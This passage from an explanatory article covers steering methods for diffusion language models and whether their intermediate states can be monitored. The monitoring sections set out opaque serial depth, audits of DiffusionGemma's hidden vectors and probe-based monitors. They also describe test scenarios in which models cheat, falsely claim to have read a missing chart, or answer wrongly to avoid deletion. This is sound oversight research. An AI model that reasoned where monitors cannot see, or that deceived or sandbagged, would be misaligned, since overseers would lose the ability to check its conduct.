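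The models were tiny and covered a narrow subject, and a current chatbot could probably meet many of the same requests through prompting alone. Still, the results are good evidence that steering a whole text at once works better for structural properties than reweighting one token at a time.

### Guidance strength and score temperature in Sigma

Sigma applies classifier-free guidance to the average embedding it predicts for each position. At each step, it makes one prediction with the context (the prompt and earlier blocks) and one with the context hidden, then combines them:

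e_w = e(hidden) + w · [e(context) − e(hidden)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction.

Score temperature, written τ, compares the prediction with the current noisy vector z instead:

e_τ = z/α + (1/τ) · [e(context) − z/α]

α is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the clean embedding. Because the noise averages to zero, z/α is a rough estimate of the clean embedding, and a τ below 1 enlarges the network's correction to that estimate. Sigma replaces e(context) with e_w in the second formula to use both settings.

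Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "cup" at (1, 0), "mug" at (0, 1) and "sink" at (−1, 0). With the context, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average embedding is (0.5, 0.3). With the context hidden, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average is (−0.1, 0.3). The current vector z/α is (0.1, 0.4), and the next denoising step will move it a tenth of the way to the prediction.

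| Setting | Prediction | z/α after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (w = 1, τ = 1) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.14, 0.39) |
| Guidance, w = 3 | (1.7, 0.3) | (0.26, 0.39) |
| Score temperature, τ = 0.5 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.18, 0.38) |
| Both | (3.3, 0.2) | (0.42, 0.38) |

Guidance changes only the first coordinate of the prediction, because the context made "cup" more likely and "sink" less likely but left "mug" at 0.3. Score temperature lengthens the whole step, doubling it at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the step would be ten times as long and would land exactly on the prediction.

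The best τ for Sigma-8B's deterministic sampler rises as the number of steps per block falls, from 0.1 with 256 steps to 0.3 with 32 and 0.8 with 4. This is probably because each step is larger when there are fewer of them, so a low τ would overshoot.

The guided prediction (1.7, 0.3) is outside the circle on which the embeddings lie. No probability-weighted average of the embeddings equals that point, so editing token probabilities could never produce it. Sigma uses the guided prediction only to move the vectors. Self-conditioning receives the ordinary prediction, and the final argmax uses ordinary logits.

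Sigma makes both predictions in one pass of the network. Yang and colleagues found that this adds less than 5% to the time of each pass when serving a single request. Most continuous models that use guidance with prompts also need to be trained with the prompt sometimes missing. Sigma doesn't need this because its training sequences often start in the middle of a document, so it has already learned to denoise a first block without context.

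### What the two settings add to Sigma's scores

With 256 steps per block, w = 3 and τ = 0.1, Sigma-8B averages 71.16% on six maths and coding tests, compared with 70.22% for NVIDIA's matched masked-diffusion model. Sigma scores higher on four of the tests and lower on the two versions of MBPP. With its deterministic sampler, Sigma averages slightly more, at 71.92%. Yang and colleagues tuned both models' samplers on the benchmarks themselves, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that Sigma is the better model. But the scores show that a model steered only through its vectors can perform about as well as one that picks tokens directly.

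It would be far behind without the two settings. The figures below are for a 3B version of Sigma trained without the loss that spreads token embeddings apart.

| Settings | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, 256 steps | 52.44 | 13.23 |
| Score temperature only (τ = 0.3), 64 steps | 68.18 | 42.93 |
| Guidance only (best w), 256 steps | 82.43 | 46.95 |
| Both (w = 2, τ = 0.1), 256 steps | 84.50 | 59.45 |

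Much of the gap in the top row would probably appear in any language model sampled this way. Without guidance or score temperature, Sigma samples from roughly its full distribution, as an autoregressive model does at temperature 1, while the baselines in these tests take the most likely token. Sampling from the full distribution is a poor way to write code because a single unlikely token can break a program. Guidance and score temperature sharpen Sigma's sampling, as the argmax does for other models.

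Too much guidance hurts performance. With τ = 0.3 and 64 steps, the same model's HumanEval score rises from 42.93% at w = 1 to 56.22% at w = 4, then falls to 31.22% at w = 16.

The best amount of sharpening also depends on how many answers the user can check. Yang and colleagues gave Sigma-3B up to 256 attempts at each MBPP problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. With one attempt, τ = 0.1 was best. As the number of attempts grew, the best value moved to 0.4, then 0.7 and finally 1.0, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The best setting for ordinary temperature depends on the number of attempts in the same way.

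### The same edits in logit space

Because Sigma computes a softmax at every step, Yang and colleagues could apply the same kind of sharpening to its logits and compare the results. Logit-space guidance extrapolates the logits, applies the softmax and only then averages the embeddings E:

e = softmax(ℓ(hidden) + w · [ℓ(context) − ℓ(hidden)]) · E

Discrete diffusion models use this form because they have no predicted embedding to extrapolate. In the example with "cup", "mug" and "sink", w = 3 gives probabilities of 0.887, 0.111 and 0.002 and an average embedding of (0.88, 0.11). This average stays within the range of the embeddings however large w becomes.

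The comparison used the same 3B model as the previous table. Each entry gives the best score, in percent, and the w that produced it.

| Test and sampler | Logit-space guidance | Embedding-space guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 64 steps, τ = 0.3 | 83.49 (w = 2) | 83.19 (w = 5) |
| GSM8K, 256 steps, τ = 1 | 76.76 (w = 2) | 82.43 (w = 10) |
| HumanEval, 64 steps, τ = 0.3 | 53.78 (w = 2) | 56.22 (w = 4) |
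| HumanEval, 256 steps, τ = 1 | 29.70 (w = 2) | 46.95 (w = 9) |

Embedding-space guidance scores clearly higher than the logit version in three settings and 0.30 points lower in the fourth. The two methods are close at low guidance strength, scoring 53.78% and 53.96% on HumanEval with 64 steps at w = 2, for example. Beyond that point, the logit version gets worse while the embedding version keeps improving.

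Rare tokens may be the reason. Suppose the context lowers "mug" from 49.99% to 39.9%, and raises "cup" from 50% to 60% and "decanter" from 0.01% to 0.1%. Logit-space guidance depends on ratios, so at w = 5 the tenfold rise gives "decanter" 88% of the probability. Embedding-space guidance depends on differences, so at the same w it gives the embedding of "cup" a weight of 1.0 and that of "decanter" about 0.005. In a vocabulary as large as Sigma's, many tiny probabilities will be inaccurate, and large ratios between them may be meaningless.

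A simpler logit edit supports this explanation. Dividing the context logits by a temperature T sharpens the prediction without using the hidden-context prediction. On GSM8K with 256 steps and neither of the usual settings, T = 1/5 raised accuracy from 52.44% to 79.11%. Logit-space guidance with w = 5 would be the same operation if the hidden-context logits were all equal, but it reached only 60.77%, so including those logits reduced the gain.

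Logit temperature works even at T = 0, where Sigma moves towards the embedding of the most likely token at each step and reaches 78.61% accuracy. Adding logit temperature to a score temperature of τ = 0.3 raises accuracy from 68.18% to 77.60%. But with embedding-space guidance at w = 5, adding a logit temperature of T = 1/2 lowers accuracy from 83.19% to 81.44%.

So for sharpening, a continuous model loses little without logit edits, and it may do better without them on coding. This is encouraging for ELF, which has no logits during denoising. But the evidence comes from one 3B model on two benchmarks, and none of these edits forbids a word or enforces a grammar.

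### Guidance without a prompt

When ELF generates text without a prompt, Hu and colleagues base the guidance on self-conditioning, in which the network receives its output from the previous step. They extrapolate from the prediction made without that output towards the one made with it. They train the network to output the guided prediction directly, so generation still takes one pass per step.

Raising the guidance strength lowers both generative perplexity and token entropy, so the text becomes more fluent but less varied. Hu and colleagues use a strength of 3 for their main free-text results. For translation and summarisation, they turn this form of guidance off and strengthen the prompt's influence with a setting of 2.

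Sigma's results suggest that, when there is a prompt, guidance works better if it extrapolates from a prediction made without the context as well as without self-conditioning. On HumanEval with 256 steps and τ = 1, removing self-conditioning alone from that prediction raised the 3B model's score from 13.23% to at most 32.50%. Also hiding the context raised it to 46.95%.

Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, found a better contrast for free text. They attach a small network, called a probe, to one of the model's early layers and train it to predict the clean embeddings. Its predictions are poor because an early layer has gathered little context. During generation, they extrapolate away from the probe's prediction and towards the full model's:

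x_guided = x_full + (λ − 1) · (x_full − x_probe)

This λ is a guidance strength, and λ = 1 means no guidance. A probe on a late layer works less well because that layer already contains most of the model's answer, leaving little difference for guidance to amplify. The probe takes about 2% of the model's computation.

On the largest ELF model, probe guidance reached a generative perplexity of 23, against 38 for ELF's own guidance. Dilip and colleagues compared the two at the same entropy, 5.40, about that of the human text in OpenWebText. Matching the entropy makes the comparison fairer, but Franca and Tong showed that a generator can still score well on both measures without producing good text. One of the guided samples contains the fluent but self-contradictory phrase "more wealthy low-income families will face property tax cuts".

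Dilip and colleagues also note that researchers don't understand well why self-conditioning or this kind of contrast improves text. Developers therefore have to find good guidance strengths by trial and error.

### No guarantees and no fixed units

Bans and grammar masks always take effect, whereas guidance only makes an outcome more likely. About one in five of Diffusion-LM's reviews lacked the fact the classifier was steering towards, and Diffinity's steering failed to meet nearly a third of its JSON constraints.

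The two kinds of control could work together. If a user bans "owl", a developer could steer the vectors away from owls during denoising and also ban the word at the final readout. In most runs, the steering would already have led to another animal before the readout, so the ban would rarely have to change a finished sentence, but it would still guarantee that the word doesn't appear.

A logit bias also multiplies a token's odds by the same factor whatever the prompt. The effect of a guidance strength such as w = 3 depends on the sampler and on how far the context moved the prediction, which varies by position and step. For the same 3B model on HumanEval, the best w was 4 with one sampler and 9 with the other. A developer who wants to make a word twice as likely has no formula for the right w and would have to measure the word's frequency over many runs.

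The usual likelihood bound leaves guidance out, so Dilip and colleagues adapted a likelihood estimate to include their probe guidance. They used it to rank the options in multiple-choice tests with a continuous model of 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy improved or stayed level in every category. These results show that the adapted estimate is useful for ranking, but not that its probabilities are calibrated.

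### Steering by reward

Developers can't write simple rules for many of the properties they care about, such as helpfulness or politeness, so they train a reward model, a network that scores text. In principle, a continuous model can follow the gradient of that score during denoising, as Diffusion-LM follows the gradient of a classifier.

Reward models are hard to use for guidance because they are trained on finished text, while the vectors in the middle of a run are noisy. Li and colleagues solved this by training classifiers on noisy vectors, but this requires new training for every property and every diffusion model. Scoring the denoiser's prediction of the clean embeddings avoids that training, but early predictions are averages of possible embeddings, and reward models haven't been trained to score a vector halfway between "cup" and "mug".

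Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, offer another way. They distil a continuous model into a flow map, a network that jumps from any noise level to any other in one pass. For steering, the model jumps from the current vectors z to a finished text X(z), the reward model scores that text, and the gradient travels back through the jump:

z ← z + η · ∇_z R(X(z))

where R is the reward and η sets the size of the adjustment. The reward model then needs training only on clean text. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman also counts reward-based steering among the main benefits of distillation.

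A very accurate flow map could make this harder. In the two-token example, the starting noise determines whether a run ends exactly at A or B. A small change to that noise almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Trained networks are smoother than this ideal, so they do have a gradient to follow, but it comes from their imprecision and might not point towards better text.

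Discrete diffusion models face the problem more directly, because no gradient can pass through a token. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in earlier methods. Giving the reward model a weighted average of token embeddings produces an accurate gradient but an unreliable score, while giving it sampled tokens produces a reliable score but an inaccurate gradient. Their method mixes the two inputs for each token, in proportions set by the entropy of the diffusion model's prediction. They report that this kept the score reliable and the gradient accurate in tests on models with 7 billion parameters.

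Reward steering also takes a lot of computation, since every decoding step runs the diffusion model and then sends a gradient back through the reward model. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reduces this computation for masked models by reusing one gradient for several tokens, which made generation up to 4.4 times as fast as steering one token at a time, with similar quality. Continuous models don't have to steer one token at a time, but they still have to run the reward model at each step, so a distilled model that needs only a few steps has a clear advantage.

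In any design, steering can only be as good as the classifier or reward model that guides it. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, following its gradient will make the text sound more confident whether or not the facts are right. Measuring success with the same reward model would hide the error, because the score would still rise. Li and colleagues checked Diffusion-LM's parse trees with a separate, off-the-shelf parser, and developers who steer by reward need an independent test too.

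## Can people read and monitor the steps between noise and text?

Developers want to check how a language model reached its final text. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that signs of cheating on a task often appear only in the chain of thought, and that monitors with access to it strongly outperform monitors without it.

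A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has nothing to read if the model reasons in vectors. How much this matters depends on how much the model can compute between readable states and on whether anyone can translate the vectors.

### Opaque serial depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers. While a transformer computes one token, information only moves up through its layers. To get a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to output a token and take it as input. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text.

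*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state. To measure it, they write the network as a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each, mark the readable points and look for the longest path between them. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

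Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 4 steps. The output layer multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps, so the total depth is 9.

A giant lookup table could compute any function in very few steps, so the definition allows only circuits of reasonable size. Finding the shallowest such circuit is probably intractable, so published depths are upper bounds.

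For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the internal vectors and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

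Passing unreadable vectors from one run of the network to the next adds much more depth to the computation that people can't read. A model that fed its own vectors back in for 1,000 steps of reasoning would have 1,000 times the depth of a single run. Denoising steps multiply the depth in the same way, unless people can read what passes between them.

### What DiffusionGemma passes between steps

Google DeepMind audited its own model on this point in June 2026. DiffusionGemma counts as a discrete diffusion model because its canvas always consists of tokens. But it also uses self-conditioning, so each step receives a vector for every position as well as a token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

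p = softmax(logits / τ), s = FFW(p · E)

Here E is the table of token embeddings, so p · E is the average of those embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. FFW is a small feedforward network, and the temperature τ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run. The model adds s to the embedding of the token on the canvas. A position that shows a random token can therefore carry 60% "cup" and 30% "mug" in its vector, and someone reading the canvas would not see this.

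Engels and colleagues calculated the depth twice, once counting these vectors as readable and once counting them as unreadable. They compared the results with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model from which Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
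| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes 48 denoising steps, the maximum for one canvas. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the depth to about a third and makes it roughly ten times Gemma's. The absolute figures are also somewhat inflated. Both models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the software that calculates depth counts the sorting this involves, although the result doesn't depend on it. This overcounting probably explains why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a depth of only 13,750.

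### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Whether 1.1 or 28.6 is the right ratio depends on what the vectors contain. Engels and colleagues tested this by removing most of the information from them. They kept the probabilities of a few tokens at every step and position, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and computed the average embedding from the resulting distribution. The vectors passed to the next step could then contain information about which few tokens were likely and how much probability was left over, but not about how the model had divided the remainder.

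One rule kept the k most likely tokens, and the other kept every token with a probability above p. Keeping the top 8 tokens, or every token above 3%, was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. At most 33 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary can exceed 3% at once. Applying these rules is a fairly harsh test, since the model never saw leftover probability spread evenly in training and might do worse for that reason alone.

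Keeping fewer than 8 tokens lowered the scores. In a follow-up study, other researchers traced most of this loss to the sampler. With truncated vectors, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. Doubling the maximum number of steps to 96, raising the temperature and accepting fewer tokens per step largely prevented this, even when each vector kept only its most likely token. So on ordinary reasoning tasks, DiffusionGemma seems to need little from its vectors beyond the most likely token at each position.

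### What the kept tokens were

A short list of tokens is only readable if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. A model could in principle use "cup" as a private code for something else. To check, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 real user prompts, with 48 steps per canvas, and compared the kept tokens at each step with the final text. They sorted each token into the first category that fitted:

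1. It matches the final token at that position.
2. It matches a final token up to ten positions away.
3. It is similar to the final token at that position, meaning that it is among the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings.
4. It is similar to a final token up to ten positions away.
5. It fits none of these.

With the 3% rule, more than 85% of the kept tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. The categories are broad, but chance could not explain this result, because 21 positions with 51 tokens each cover at most 1,071 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common words such as "the" match more easily, since they occur near almost any position.

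The top-8 rule left many more tokens unexplained than the 3% rule, especially late in the run. By then the model may give "cup" 99.9%, so the other seven tokens share at most 0.1%. Those seven are probably noise, but the top-8 rule still passes them to the next step, so Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% rule drops such tokens, so its results are better evidence that the vectors are readable.

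Some of the unexplained tokens above 3% may also be readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters*, the researchers' summary of the audit, suggests that these could be guesses at a different phrasing or intermediate results that the model later replaces.

The audit shows that DiffusionGemma can do without the discarded information on these benchmarks, but the unmodified model may still use it. The scores are averages, so they would hardly change if a few problems depended on the full vectors.

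### Readable snapshots and unclear reasoning

Even if people can read every intermediate state, they may not understand how one led to the next. Engels and colleagues call being able to read the states variable transparency, and being able to understand the steps between them algorithmic transparency. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one state reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7". The model has changed its best guess, but neither state shows why.

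In an autoregressive model, a token can depend only on earlier tokens, whereas any token within a DiffusionGemma canvas can influence any other. Engels and colleagues followed individual runs step by step to see how the model uses this flexibility.

**The model can correct an answer using reasoning that comes later in the text.** In one example, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 4, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. (The count is 8 if 400, the square of 20, is left out.) An autoregressive model would have had to choose a number before writing any reasoning. But an early wrong answer sometimes stays in place, particularly when changing it would shift all the words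 that follow.

**It can hold competing sequences at once.** One step earlier in the same run, the model was split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit number. Because a second digit moves every later word one place to the right, the canvas held two overlapping versions of the sentence. A monitor that reads the most likely token at each position could mix words from both and produce a sentence that matches neither.

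Here the two versions differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues found no convincing case of two sentences with clearly different content, but the follow-up study found something close to one. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma first settled on a phrase about falling leaves, but "All for one and one for all" rose from almost no probability and eventually replaced it. When the researchers set the second phrase's probability to zero partway through, the first could remain to the end. A monitor that read only the top tokens would have missed the winning phrase until late in the run, but one that also read the runners-up could have detected it earlier.

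**The model can calculate with less likely candidates.** In the follow-up study, researchers also asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually answered G and J. Partway through a run, the researchers added some probability to H in the first position but kept G as the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter had changed from J to K, which is three places after H. When they added several letters at once, the probabilities of the matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict. They saw no significant effect when the task was to multiply the letter's position in the alphabet by three. The vectors can therefore support some parallel calculation, although the researchers added the extra candidates themselves in this test.

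**The model can use a digit that never appears in the output.** Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence similar to Fibonacci's, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told the model to write "Gold" in place of any final 3. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need the 13 to calculate the next term, 21. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, worked out the later terms, and then replaced the digit with "Gold", so someone who reads only the finished text can't see the value used in the calculation. In other runs, the model failed to replace the 3.

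Some of the unusual behaviour is harmless and even useful to a monitor. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be blank, and the finished answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, it often produced the main loop before the variable definitions and comments above it. The order in which tokens settle can therefore reveal how the model put the program together, which can't be seen from the finished program.

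The order in which the answer and the written reasoning settle also matters for judging whether the reasoning influenced the answer. The follow-up study replaced parts of the reasoning with random tokens and checked whether the answer changed. On easy problems it usually didn't, and in those runs the answer had settled before the reasoning. On harder problems the answer depended more on the reasoning and settled later. An explanation that DiffusionGemma writes after settling on its answer may look the same in the final text as one that produced the answer, so a monitor would need the intermediate steps to tell them apart.

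Engels and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models. The case studies are hand-picked, and nobody has measured how often these behaviours occur in normal use.

### Monitorability tests

Monitorability is how well a monitor reading a model's output can infer specified facts about its behaviour. Engels and colleagues measured it in both DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, using tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025.

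In one kind of test, the prompt contains a hint or a user's opinion, and the monitor has to detect from the response whether this influenced the model. In another, the problem can only be solved with certain theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one. In a third, the model has a chance to misbehave. For example, the prompt asks about a chart but omits the image, and the monitor has to detect whether the model falsely claims to have read it.

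The two models were about equally monitorable, but only six of the twelve test sets allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model didn't respond enough to the added hint or opinion. In the sixth, the chart test, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect. The excluded sets include the only two about deliberate deception, which are the chart test and one in which a model might answer wrongly on purpose to avoid deletion. The result is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's text reveals the influence of hints about as well as Gemma's does, but it provides no evidence about deception.

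DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought on every test, which complicates the comparison. The last stage of training, a mix of reinforcement learning and distillation, is a likely reason, since the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says it made the model's outputs nearly half as long. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the shorter chains should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor, but it still matched Gemma.

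The other difference probably made DiffusionGemma easier to monitor. The model writes 256 tokens at a time, then starts a new canvas that can draw on the finished ones only as text. A 2,048-token response therefore consists of eight readable blocks, and between blocks the model works much like an autoregressive one. Reasoning that fits on a single canvas might be harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it will matter more if developers make canvases larger.

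The monitors read only the finished responses. Adding the likely tokens from every step might help them, but it would also make their input much longer. With 12 steps per canvas, including only the most likely token at each position would still give a monitor 12 versions of every passage.

### A stricter standard for what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would not accept the lower depth figure for DiffusionGemma. Their version of the measure treats a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning the model learned from human text and that later training has not turned into another kind of data. An average of token embeddings fails this test, so they count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, along with continuous diffusion models such as Plaid. LLaDA and Dream have low depth because they pass only tokens between steps.

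Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a more permissive view. They consider a state readable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or if developers trained it mainly to imitate human text. They argue that probabilities over ordinary tokens and the outputs of diffusion steps both qualify. In training, developers usually apply one denoising step and compare the result with real text or its embeddings, so the model isn't rewarded for turning that output into a private code that helps later steps.

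The two standards suit different decisions. Sheffield and colleagues want a number that developers can calculate before they train a model, when nobody can yet test whether its vectors are readable. But their measure counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it incomprehensible, and it counts vectors as opaque even if researchers have translated them successfully. For DiffusionGemma as released, the truncation test is better evidence than a rule about its architecture.

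Their concern applies more to future models. They think reading a model's internals is unlikely to fully replace a written chain of thought, and predict that it will work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that their results depend heavily on how Google DeepMind designed and trained this model, and that a large amount of reinforcement learning on final answers could make such vectors much harder to interpret.

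Depth is also only an indirect sign of how hard a model is to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think a deeper architecture may have contributed, though the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even within that limit, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

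### What carries over to LangFlow and Sigma

No one appears to have published a comparable audit of a continuous diffusion language model. Models with a softmax at every step would be the easiest to audit, because they compute the same kind of average embedding as DiffusionGemma. But they also pass noisy vectors between steps, instead of DiffusionGemma's canvas of tokens, and those vectors could carry hidden information too.

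The truncation test can cover both channels. With the straight-line path from ELF, a denoising step of length h changes the vectors to

z_new = (1 − a) · z + a · x_pred, where a = h / (1 − t)

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the latest prediction. For example, after two steps of length 0.25 from pure noise ε, the state is ½ε + ⅙x₁ + ⅓x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two predictions. Other noise schedules change the weights, but with a deterministic sampler the state is always a mixture of the starting noise and past predictions. If researchers cut every prediction down to a few tokens, the noisy vectors would contain only those tokens and random numbers drawn before the run began.

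If LangFlow or Sigma kept its performance under this test, people could follow a run by reading a few tokens at each position and step. Either model might well do worse than DiffusionGemma, because early in a run the probabilities for a word deep in the text are spread over many candidates, and few would pass a 3% threshold. DiffusionGemma's low temperature pushes more of its candidates above the threshold.

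Sigma has the advantage of turning each block of 32 tokens into words before starting the next, so it produces a 2,048-token response in 64 readable blocks. If the vectors within a block were unreadable, distilling the sampler would cut the longest unreadable stretch from 256 passes to 8.

How developers train these models may affect readability more than the number of steps does. Distillation and reinforcement learning can both reward an intermediate state for what it contributes to the final result. The most worrying method sends a reward's gradient back through the whole generation process, which directly adjusts each vector to be useful to later steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that training through several diffusion steps at once would remove their reason for expecting readable states. Such training is easier with continuous models than with discrete ones.

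### ELF's early states and CALM's vectors

ELF has no token probabilities during denoising, so there are none to truncate. Researchers can run its decoder on each intermediate prediction, as Du and Ma did, but the earliest readings are very uncertain. This method is also less direct than reading DiffusionGemma's token probabilities, which account for everything in the vectors it builds from them. ELF's network outputs a vector of 512 numbers directly, and the decoder's output may not capture all the information in that vector.

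Simple linear readouts work very well on ELF's finished vectors, but they don't show whether people can read and monitor the earlier steps, because a readable final state shows what the text is without showing how the model arrived at it.

A stricter test would decode ELF's prediction into text at each step, then encode that text again with T5 before continuing, so that only words pass from one prediction to the next. Diffusion-LM's clamping trick does something similar with single words. ELF's early text would be close to gibberish, so quality would probably suffer. The drop in quality would measure how much the model relies on information that the decoded text doesn't contain.

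ELF's opaque depth grows with its number of steps, so 32 steps give about 32 times the depth of one pass. The one-step distilled version has a depth close to that of an autoregressive model of the same size, but it writes up to 1,024 tokens without producing any intermediate text. This version is too shallow for long chains of hidden reasoning, and it can do long chains of visible reasoning only if a developer has it write in several rounds.

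CALM's compressed vectors are hard to read with simple tools, but this is less of a problem for monitoring because each chunk depends on the decoded tokens of the earlier ones. The model's reasoning therefore still passes through text every four tokens. It would no longer have to if a developer fed the vectors back into the model in place of the decoded tokens.

### Reading vectors that stand in for reasoning

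Autoregressive models with latent reasoning provide more evidence on translating vectors. They replace the written chain of thought with a few vectors, usually by feeding the network's last internal vector back in as the next input. Researchers most often read these vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares monitors for written and latent reasoning. The latent reasoning came from two methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, both built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. CODI trains the model to match its own written reasoning with vectors. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder that turns each vector into the corresponding reasoning step.

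Ferreira and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020". The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model would have answered otherwise. Because some models ignored hints at first, the researchers fine-tuned all of them to rely on hints to varying degrees. The table gives approximate average AUROC for monitors trained on labelled examples from the same task, where 0.5 is chance.

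| What the monitor reads | Maths, written reasoning | Maths, CODI | Maths, SIM-CoT | Questions, written reasoning | Questions, CODI | Questions, SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary output | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Output of the logit lens | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Output of SIM-CoT's decoder | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | 0.80 |
| Internal vectors at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

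In maths, the logit lens recovered most of what a monitor loses when the reasoning is no longer in words. Its output was noisy but often contained numbers from the calculation. These numbers help the monitor because a model that copies a hint tends to contradict its own working. With written reasoning, the final answer disagreed with the last computed step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the others.

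On common-sense questions, the logit lens added nothing because it mostly produced unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder began every step with "People". Written reasoning also helped little, because a model can easily write plausible support for whichever answer the hint suggests. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

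The bottom row comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads internal vectors. Probes did well overall, but some scored lower on a different set of questions. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.53 for the SIM-CoT probe and from 0.91 to 0.74 for the CODI probe. A probe also detects only the behaviour it was trained to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody was looking for.

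In the follow-up study, probes that the researchers had trained on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts largely worked on DiffusionGemma without retraining. They probably transferred because DiffusionGemma was made from Gemma 4, so probes might also transfer to Sigma, which NVIDIA initialised from an autoregressive model, but not to ELF.

### Information that is present but unused

A monitor can also find patterns in vectors that have no effect on the answer. However, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that their reasoning vectors carry meaning and that researchers can steer the model by changing them.

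*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier studies had taken as signs of reasoning in latent models also appeared in comparison models that didn't feed vectors back, and even in untrained models. An untrained model can't be reasoning, so these patterns alone don't show that a model is reasoning. The study did find that some latent vectors influence the answer, often through only a few directions, and that vectors with little influence barely changed from step to step.

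*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result in three tasks about taking a stance. Researchers could identify the relevant information in the latent vectors, but changing the vectors altered the written output much less than a comparable change did in models that reason in words. They suggest that changes made during latent reasoning may get lost when the model switches back to language.

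These results suggest that tests that intervene on the model are better evidence than tests that only read it. One test of the first kind truncates DiffusionGemma's vectors to remove information and measures the effect on performance. Decoding ELF's intermediate states without changing them is weaker evidence, because the decoded text may not be what the next step uses.

Latent reasoning models are only partly comparable to diffusion models. ELF's vectors may be easier to read than latent reasoning vectors, because ELF learns to predict the embeddings of real text at every step, while developers train latent reasoning vectors mainly to help produce the right answer. But ELF also refines hundreds of vectors together, which could make them harder to read than the vectors in studies of latent reasoning, which deal with only a handful, one after another.

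### Translating activations into sentences

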